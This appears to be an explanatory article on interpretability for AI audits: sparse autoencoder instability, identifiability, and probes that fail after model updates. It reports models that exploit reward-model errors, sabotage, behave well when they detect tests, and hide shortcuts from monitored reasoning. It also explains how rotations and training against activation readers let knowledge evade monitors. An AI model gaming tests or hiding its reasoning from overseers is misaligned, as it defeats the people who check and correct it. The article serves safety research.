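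The main obstacle is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of an explanation, or a way to find one for a large network. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs, according to its *Competing with sampling*. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes anomaly detection as "mostly on the back burner" and says nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC's current plan is to watch a network during training and record structure as it forms. One reason is that an adversary could, in principle, scramble a finished network so thoroughly that studying its weights would reveal nothing beyond its behaviour.

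In *Returning to ARC*, the returning executive director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. The plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation isn't much harder than producing the phenomenon by training, and the director puts the chance of that below 50%.

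## What can an audit conclude when the features it finds are not unique?

Auditors can still conclude that a model holds certain information, and that changing its activations in a specified way changes its behaviour. They have weaker grounds for saying a feature is a particular human concept, and the weakest for saying the model represents nothing dangerous. An audit investigates whether a model has hidden or unwanted goals and behaviours, usually before its release. A common way to look for features is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but two SAEs trained on the same activations can find quite different features.

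### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations in two steps:

1. An encoder turns an activation h into a long list of coefficients z, most of which are zero.
2. A decoder multiplies each coefficient by its own direction and adds up the results, ĥ = Dz + b, to get something close to h.

The directions in D form the dictionary, and a *feature* is one direction together with its coefficient. A layer with 768 numbers might have a dictionary of 32,768 features. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖². The popular TopK design keeps the coefficients sparse by setting all but the k largest to zero. An older design penalises their sum (an L1 penalty). Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is active and describe what they have in common, often with help from a language model.

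Several dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Suppose the activations lie in a plane, spread evenly around the origin. Three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reconstruct all of them, using at most two positive coefficients at a time. Three directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees can do the same, and so can any other rotation of the three. Which dictionary training finds then depends on the random starting weights. If the activations lay only along the first three directions, the first dictionary would need just one coefficient per activation, and limiting each activation to one coefficient would rule out the rotated dictionaries.

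### One layer, nine dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much the starting weights affect the features an SAE learns. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the random seed differed.

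The order of features in a dictionary means nothing, so they paired each feature in one SAE with one in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder's directions and once for the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time, which allows an angle of about 46 degrees. (By this rule the two dictionaries in the plane share nothing, since their directions are 60 degrees apart.)

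Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of these unshared features still had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it would be active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its closest available partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and was active on short groups of characters inside longer words. An auditor with only the other SAE would therefore have missed an easily understood feature.

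The overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries, and SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones. Earlier studies, which used L1 penalties and smaller dictionaries, had found that over 90% of features were shared in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be read as a full list of the features a model uses.

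### Unstable features in stable subspaces

A feature found by one SAE may fail to reappear in a second because the second missed something, or because it described the same region of activation space with different directions. To tell these explanations apart, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to that feature's direction was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

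About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who also required the encoder directions to match and used different models and larger dictionaries.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much each group matters by switching off its features. Unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones), so the researchers switched off four times as many of them. Even so, the reconstruction hardly changed, and when they put it back into GPT-2, the model's predictions got only slightly worse. Switching off the stable features did far more harm. The features' descriptions also differed, with "substring" appearing in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, and "phrase" in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

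The unstable features also occupied fewer effective dimensions, 59–65% of the layer's width compared with 80–81% for the stable ones. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features approximated the space spanned by another's well, even though the individual features did not match. This would happen if every run found the same plane but placed its three directions at a different angle.

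An artificial example shows that this can produce instability on its own. Gerasimov and colleagues built activations from 100 known features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. They note that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

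Other designs are more stable, but they usually have drawbacks. Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary for several values of k at once, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

| Design | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
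| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

Longer training doesn't solve the problem, since the share of unstable features levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success by pooling features from many runs, keeping those that reappeared most often and training briefly from there. The resulting dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

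When SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost none of their features were stable, yet the descriptions of those features could still score well. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Retraining the SAE to see whether the feature reappears is a useful check.

### Can a dictionary be made identifiable?

Two SAEs with identical dictionaries may still activate different features on the same input. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE nearly identifiable if separate training runs with unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and almost the same coefficients, up to order and sign. They prove that almost identical dictionaries don't guarantee almost identical coefficients. For some dictionaries, given any encoder, there is another that reconstructs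 the data equally well but activates different features on some inputs.

A dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) can represent the activation (2, 1) as twice the first direction plus the second, or as the first direction plus 1.41 times the third. Both use two features, so the feature count doesn't favor either one. An auditor who watches the second feature may therefore see a 1 or a 0, depending on the encoder.

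Their positive theorem rules this out with a condition on length. Take all the features that are active in either of two inputs. Any combination z of them must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ, which keeps the features close to perpendicular. The three directions above fail if two inputs use all of them between them, because the coefficients 1, 1 and −1.41 add up to nothing. The theorem also assumes that the reconstruction error is small on practically every input, that the coefficients vary enough, and that no two features always occur together. The last assumption matters for the vault. If the diamond is present exactly when the screen shows it, in all the data used to train the SAE, the theorem doesn't cover the two features that an auditor most needs to separate.

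Nelson and colleagues first allowed negative coefficients in the TopK design, then added a penalty that encourages the length condition, and finally replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output five times. The table shows how well the active features agreed between runs. A score of 1 means both runs activated exactly the same features on every input.

| Design | Synthetic data | Pythia 160M | DINOv2 (vision) |
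|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| With the penalty too | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| With the better encoder too | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

The full method almost solves the problem on synthetic data, but on real activations its runs agreed less than those of the ordinary design. On Pythia, however, its coefficient sizes agreed better than TopK's. With 40 active features per input, a score of 0.398 means about 23 match, and 0.631 means about 31. The full method also had the lowest reconstruction error, so Nelson and colleagues suspect that it fails on real models because training gets stuck.

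Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, prove a more general theorem. They treat the concepts as hidden variables with some distribution, and the activations as the result of mixing them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If two such models produce the same distribution of activations, some re-encoding of the concepts turns one model into the other.
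2. The re-encoding has to turn the first model's distribution of concepts into another that the assumptions allow.
3. It also has to turn the first model's way of mixing into another that the assumptions allow.
4. If the only re-encodings that pass both tests are harmless, such as reordering, the concepts are identifiable.

For this to work, the mixing must be continuous and, apart from a fixed kind of noise, must give different results for different settings of the concepts. All the permitted distributions must also cover the same settings. The theorem recovers familiar results, such as the need for non-Gaussian variables in independent component analysis.

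If mixing is linear and at most s concepts are active at once, the concepts in a dictionary are identifiable up to order and scale when any 2s of its directions are linearly independent. Ordinary SAEs don't enforce this condition, so they don't guarantee identifiability, but one can check a dictionary after training. The artificial example of Gerasimov and colleagues violates the condition badly. It has 8 features active at a time, so any 16 directions would have to be independent, but some of its features share a plane, where any three directions are dependent. If real models also have groups of features that share a few dimensions, no seed will give the "right" directions within a group, and auditors would do better to report the group.

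### Doing without a dictionary

One response is to avoid learning a dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that a network's own neurons are its natural building blocks. The main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image network. Researchers had found almost no understandable neurons in its last layer, but with architectural improvements made for other reasons, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

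If it holds for large language models, the dependence of dictionaries on the random seed would matter much less, because everyone who studies a given network sees the same neurons. Auditors would still have to decide what each neuron represents, and a dangerous concept could still be spread across many neurons.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, computes a read-out from the network itself. It averages, over many positions in text, how small changes in a layer's activations would affect later computation, and turns the result into one linear map that reads out concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version, which groups the activations first and gives little weight to groups with poor read-outs, brings out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. The lens has no dictionary to retrain, but the choice of texts, groups and weights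 still affects what an auditor sees.

### Which claims survive a new dictionary?

How much any of this matters depends on what the auditor wants to claim.

| Claim | What the auditor has to show | After training another dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| This information is present | A reader gets it right on new inputs, and a control does not | Still true |
| This feature drives this behaviour | Changing the feature changes the behaviour | The effect remains, but other features may have it too |
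| This feature is the concept we named | It follows the concept where rival concepts differ | May have no counterpart |
| Nothing dangerous is represented | The search would have found it | May be overturned |

In the earlier example of the plane, the horizontal axis can represent whether the diamond is in the vault, and the vertical axis what the screen shows. In the first dictionary, with coefficients z₁, z₂ and z₃, the horizontal position is z₁ − ½z₂ − ½z₃. In the rotated dictionary, with coefficients w₁, w₂ and w₃, it is ½w₁ − w₂ + ½w₃. A linear probe can recover the diamond's presence from either set of coefficients, or directly from the activations without a dictionary.

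Next, suppose the auditor adds the first dictionary's direction at 0 degrees to the activations and the model's answer changes. That effect is a fact about the network, whichever dictionary is used. But in the rotated dictionary, the added vector is one unit of the feature at 60 degrees plus one unit of the feature at 300. The auditor can therefore conclude that adding this vector alters the answer, but not that a single feature controls it.

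A feature's name is the least reliable part of the finding. The first auditor may call the feature at 0 degrees "diamond present", but the second auditor has no feature within 45 degrees of that direction. The second auditor's features at 60 and 300 degrees mix the diamond with the screen, and the one at 180 degrees points the opposite way, towards "diamond absent". If the second auditor searches a list of feature descriptions for "diamond present" and finds nothing, they would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't represent the diamond's presence.

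Joshi and colleagues sort such claims by the kind of evidence behind them. Observation shows that a feature and a behaviour occur together. Intervention shows that changing the feature changes the behaviour on average, over the inputs tested. A counterfactual claim, about what the model would have done on a particular input if the feature had been different, also requires specifying what stays fixed. For example, an auditor may find that adding a direction makes a model refuse more requests. This doesn't show that the direction is the only refusal mechanism, since others may produce the same refusals. Méloux and colleagues, for instance, found many circuits that worked perfectly in tiny XOR networks.

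They also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so it is better evidence of unclear wording than of false results.

How much ambiguity is acceptable also depends on how the features will be used. According to Joshi and colleagues, a yes-or-no classifier works under any invertible linear transformation of the representation, plus a shift. Steering needs only the right group of dimensions for a concept, while editing one piece of knowledge needs the individual variables. The reproducible subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found might therefore be enough for steering but not for editing.

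### Why absence is the hardest claim

An auditor needs only one successful reader to show that something is present, but has to rule out every reader to show that it is absent, and each dictionary covers only some of them.

If 35% of the 32,768 features in each of Paulo and Belrose's nine dictionaries appeared in no other, the nine together contained about 103,000 such features. Many of these may be different directions in the same subspaces, so the count overstates how much new information they hold. Still, a search through the descriptions in one dictionary covers a small part of what the same method could have found.

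More runs help if the method finds the feature only some of the time. If the feature appears in 30% of runs, one dictionary has a 70% chance of missing it, but ten independent dictionaries have only about a 3% chance of all missing it. More runs don't help if the method can't find the feature at all, for instance because the training texts never required it. Ten dictionaries may all lack a feature because they share the same data and design, in which case further runs would repeat the result, but it would still depend on those arbitrary choices.

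An audit can also miss variables that fall in the reconstruction error. The TopK dictionaries in GPT-2 explained 89.2% of the variance, so an auditor could not inspect the remaining 10.8%. A variable that accounts for 0.1% of the variance could be missing without noticeably changing the score.

It also doesn't help much that unstable features matter little on average. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million, and switching it off raises the prediction loss on that token by 5. The average loss then rises by only 0.000005, even if the model decides to disable a camera at that token. Rare and dangerous features could therefore look just like unimportant ones by this measure.

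The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of relying on interpretability for safety. An honest claim that a feature is absent could also become outdated if the model's encoding later changes.

The best available evidence that a problem is absent is probably indirect. People can build models with known problems, hide them among ordinary ones and measure how often auditors find them.

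### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes how researchers taught a model about errors in reward models, which score AI assistants' answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model began to do what it had been taught reward models rate highly, including things that training had never rewarded. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. The teams' techniques included SAEs. Later that year, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that others could test auditing methods on it.

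This is good evidence that SAE features can help find something that is there. The exercise can't show how much of the success came from the SAEs, and results from a single hidden objective are weak evidence of how many others the same teams would miss.

Auditors can sometimes detect sabotage without examining a model's internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each of five models, three of which researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. A human auditor who read the results correctly identified which models were saboteurs within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three, because the evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of conversations.

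The saboteurs made no attempt to hide, and some even wrote about sabotage in their reasoning. There were also only three of them, and a method that catches 37% of saboteurs would catch all three about one time in twenty. Treutlein and colleagues point out that a model that notices it is being tested could behave well throughout such an audit.

Auditors had already faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0% because it detected the tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers therefore steered its activations away from evaluation awareness during the pre-release audit. If a model misbehaves more under such steering than under random changes of the same size, auditors have learned something important, even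 if they can't say exactly which concept they suppressed. If it still behaves well, the steering may have left some evaluation awareness in place.

Auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 used a tool that describes activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which trains one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

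Here, too, many descriptions could allow an equally good reconstruction, and the two copies could develop a private code, like the reporters in the ELK prize proposals. The researchers acknowledge that nothing in training directly rewards descriptions for being faithful. They therefore confirmed their audit findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate deliberately misaligned models, agents with the tool also did better than those without it.

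By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully breaking networks down into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic's system card (its published testing report) for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 describes Mythos 5.2 as much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The team therefore wants to monitor activations directly. It also investigates real incidents, such as attacks by AI systems on other people's computers, to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Each investigation concerns one known event, so its findings are easier to settle than a claim that a model has no bad tendencies.

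### Does an audit need unique features?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends working directly on problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on tasks with clear results. On this view, it doesn't matter whether another dictionary exists, as long as the one in use helps with those tasks.

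Some of the evidence supports them. Nelson and colleagues compared four SAE designs on Pythia, and the one with negative coefficients had the most consistent active features. Yet it did slightly worse than the ordinary TopK design on all four tests of usefulness, which measured how well the SAE preserved the model's predictions, detected given concepts, removed misleading correlations and changed one concept without disturbing others. So a more stable dictionary isn't necessarily more useful, at least in a small model. The audits above also worked without a unique dictionary.

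Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in real use. They cite probes that are built on SAE features and stop working when the inputs change. In the vault, a feature that follows the screen passes every test in which the screen is right. A pragmatist can answer that auditors need a better test, such as a staged theft that the screen doesn't show. That seems right, and auditors can run such a test without proving anything about identifiability. But each test covers only the kinds of tampering people thought to stage.

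The pragmatic approach therefore works well when an audit is looking for problems. A feature that seems to represent a hidden goal is a lead, and auditors can confirm it by provoking the behaviour, checking the training data or trying another tool. If the feature is a quirk of one seed, they have lost some time. But when an audit is meant to clear a model for release, finding nothing could mean either that the model is safe or that the dictionary was unhelpful. Auditors then need to know how often their tools miss problems, and the exercises that measure this use models with deliberately planted problems.

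## Could knowledge shift into an encoding that an existing reader misses?

Knowledge could shift in this way because some changes to a network's weights rearrange its activations but leave every output the same. A reader fitted before such a change can fail after it, even though the network still contains the same information. Ordinary further training also makes readers fail, but people can usually repair them. Repair is much less certain if the reader's outputs were part of the training signal.

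### Reordering and rescaling units

A ReLU unit is a neuron that outputs its input when that input is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose one such unit in the SmartVault's predictor outputs 3 when the diamond is in the vault and 0 when it isn't. A reader returns "yes" when this output is above 1.5.

Now divide the unit's incoming weights and its bias by 10, and multiply its outgoing weights by 10. The unit outputs 0.3 instead of 3, but the next layer receives exactly what it did before. The predictor's forecasts don't change, and the reader answers "no" every time. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule, which holds for any positive number α:

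a · r(w·x + b) = (a/α) · r(αw·x + αb)

Here r is the ReLU function, w and b are the incoming weights and the bias, and a is the outgoing weight. A negative α would turn positive inputs into negative ones, which the unit sets to 0.

We can also swap the unit with another in the same layer, such as one for the lamp's brightness, if we move all their weights with them. The reader's output then depends on the lamp's brightness. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and the network's outputs are the same for all of them.

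*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) studies when a network's function determines its parameters, apart from these two changes. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that some networks have no symmetries beyond these two, and that random weights have a nonzero probability of producing such a network. It also describes four ways other symmetries can arise.

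### Rotating a transformer's main stream

Every block in a transformer reads from a shared vector, the *residual stream*, and adds its result to it. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024), a paper on compressing language models, showed that rotating this vector need not change the model's output. Let x be the vector, Q a rotation, and W_out σ(W_in x) the result of one block, where σ stands for its nonlinear units.

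1. Rotate the embeddings, so that the stream starts as Qx.
2. Replace each matrix that reads from the stream, W_in, with W_in Qᵀ. The nonlinear units then receive W_in QᵀQx = W_in x, as before.
3. Replace each matrix that writes to the stream, W_out, with QW_out. The block's result is then the old result, rotated, so it fits the rotated stream.

Many transformers also rescale the stream before each block with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its size. A rotation doesn't change the size, but any learned scaling in this step has to be moved into the neighbouring weights before rotating, as *QuaRot* (2024) explains. Some models instead use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average and so treats one direction differently from the rest. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to rewrite such models before rotating them.

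Suppose the stream holds (2, 1) when the diamond is in the vault and (−2, 1) when it isn't, and a reader outputs "yes" if the first number is positive. A 90-degree rotation Q turns these into (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The reader now outputs "no" in both cases, even though the sign of the second number now distinguishes them. Anyone who knows Q can repair the reader with the conversion rule for probes. But engineers who rotate a model to compress it could break every probe on its stream without noticing any change in its behaviour.

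### What limits the freedom

*ARO* (2026) points out that rotating the residual stream preserves the computation exactly only if the embeddings, all the layers and the output head share the same rotation. If a model had changed only by such a rotation, a map fitted at one layer would repair the readers at every layer.

Nonlinear units restrict the changes further. Suppose two ReLU units receive the inputs (−1, 1) in one scene and (−1, 2) in another, so their outputs are (0, 1) and (0, 2). If we first rotate the inputs by 90 degrees, they become (−1, −1) and (−2, −1). The outputs are then (0, 0) for both scenes, and no later layer can recover the difference. This is why the rotation in a transformer has to be undone before the nonlinear units.

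Later layers also have to be able to use the information. Suppose D is whether the diamond is there and S is whether the screen shows it. If a predictor stored S and D xor S instead of S and D, any later step that needs D would first have to compute it from those two values, which takes extra units. A more elaborate scrambling would take more. Knowledge that affects what a model does must therefore stay in a form that its own later layers can decode, and in principle a reader of similar complexity could decode it too. Information that no later layer uses can take any form, but it can't influence the model's behaviour.

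If a concept has merely been rotated, a linear probe refitted on fresh labels recovers it in full.

### How far readers drift during ordinary training

Developers often change a model after fitting a reader to it. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on the language models Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then froze the probes and tested them after routine updates to the models. These updates included quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small matrices to its weights.

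| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

How often probes degraded depended heavily on the task. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar. The personal-information probes were also the weakest before any update, with a median AUROC of 0.85.

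The information seems to have survived most of this drift, since probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. In a separate test, Duan also fitted maps between the old and new activations without using labels, and this repaired all 111 failed cases.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found faster drift in small models, where probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A matrix and a shift, fitted to about 7,000 pairs of activations, restored it completely. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so training had done more than rotate the activations.

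Other readers last much longer. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe's output changes only when activations move along its weight vector, so much of a rotation can leave its accuracy intact. The prompts came from the same collection that Duan used for the most stable probes, so the choice of concept may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

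A probe's answers can change even when its AUROC is stable, because AUROC measures only how the probe ranks prompts. At their original threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. At the same threshold, these probes flagged 38–68% on the models trained on a stronger model's reasoning.

A reader can also miss knowledge by looking at the wrong position. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for the authorship of a text before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Probes trained on the base model still worked well on the post-trained model at positions within the text. At the last position, where the model starts its answer, even probes trained on the post-trained model did worse than before in four of six model families. An auditor who read only that position could conclude that the knowledge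 had disappeared when it was still available a few words earlier.

### Moved, lost or merely disturbed?

A reader's failure doesn't prove that training has moved the concept. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe that scored 0.77 to 0.83 with the prompt it was trained on, but only 0.16 to 0.73 after the researchers adapted the prompt. Padding of the same length lowered the scores similarly. A test for drift therefore needs a control that changes the input in an irrelevant way.

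Information can also be lost. In another of Dingeto's experiments, training pulled a model's activations towards a simplified reconstruction of them. Newly trained probes then also failed, although the model predicted text as well as before.

With enough varied examples, these cases should lead to different results:

| What happened at this layer | Old reader | Old reader with a fitted linear map | New linear reader |
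|---|---|---|---|
| Linear re-encoding | May fail | Works | Works |
| Nonlinear re-encoding | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| Loss of the information | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Linear tools alone may not distinguish the last two rows. A more flexible reader might, but it would need a control because it could compute the concept on its own. The concept may also still be readable at another layer or position.

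### Training against the reader

A rotation of the stream leaves every output unchanged, so it leaves the ordinary training loss unchanged too. The loss therefore gives training no reason to prefer one rotated version of the network to another. Now suppose developers add a penalty whenever a reader reports something bad:

training loss = task loss + μ × reader's alarms

The rotated versions still have the same task loss, but they trigger different numbers of alarms, so the penalty alone determines which version has the lowest total loss, even if μ is tiny. Training can reduce the alarms by removing the bad behaviour, which may make the task harder, or by moving the same knowledge into an encoding the reader misses, which doesn't increase the task loss. Researchers have trained models to evade fixed readers of their activations.

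Harmless drift may cause a reader to miss cases or raise false alarms, whereas training against the reader specifically rewards missed cases. The resulting drop in detections can look like an improvement. Refitting the reader may restore it, but using the refitted reader in the training penalty creates the same pressure again.

Using a reader to reject models is less harmful than using it to correct them. Suppose 20 of 100 models are deceptive, and a reader detects 18 of them with no false alarms. If developers discard those 18, 2 of the remaining 82 are deceptive, or about 2.4%. If they instead train the 18 until the reader stops flagging them, and the training changes only the encoding, all 20 deceptive models remain and the reader detects none of them.

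### A parallel in written reasoning

People also read a model's written reasoning to find out what it is doing, and training can affect that reasoning in a similar way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) analyzes a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well.

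According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during training. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run.

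The parallel is limited because the model only had to leave some words out, whereas hiding a concept from a probe requires changing activations that later layers still need. Letting a grader see a model's reasoning doesn't always cause visible damage either. In some training of recent OpenAI models, the AI systems that graded answers could also see the written reasoning. OpenAI's analysis includes evidence that this did not make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis.

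### What developers can do

The simplest protection is to keep readers out of the training signal. This also rules out choosing training data or settings because a reader flags less when they are used. Developers can let such information into training by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function and went unnoticed long enough to affect two other models. Developers could therefore check which parts of the training code have access to a reader's results, and keep at least one reader out of all training decisions.

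A reader may be useful during training if it rewards the model for making knowledge readable, rather than for giving the reader nothing to detect. Dingeto trained small linear readers together with Pythia-160M to predict which of 64 chosen words had appeared in the text. Separate probes could then detect these words with an AUROC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 without this training. Most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps of removing the readers. With 512 words, a first version of the jointly trained reader achieved a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, and separate probes showed no improvement. The method also needs correct answers, so it can't directly make a model's knowledge readable where nobody can check it.

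Duan recommends retesting readers after any fine-tuning and, if they fail, first trying a map fitted without labels. For ELK, both the map and a full refit bring back the original ambiguity. A routine repair that uses only ordinary scenes, where D and S always agree, can replace a direct translator with a human simulator.

Developers can guard against this by keeping a set of known cases in which D and S differ, such as staged thefts that the screen doesn't show, and running every refitted reader on them. They should set aside some of these cases for testing only. The cases should also come from more than one source, because thresholds set on one source work poorly on others. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection caught only 19–34% of those in another.
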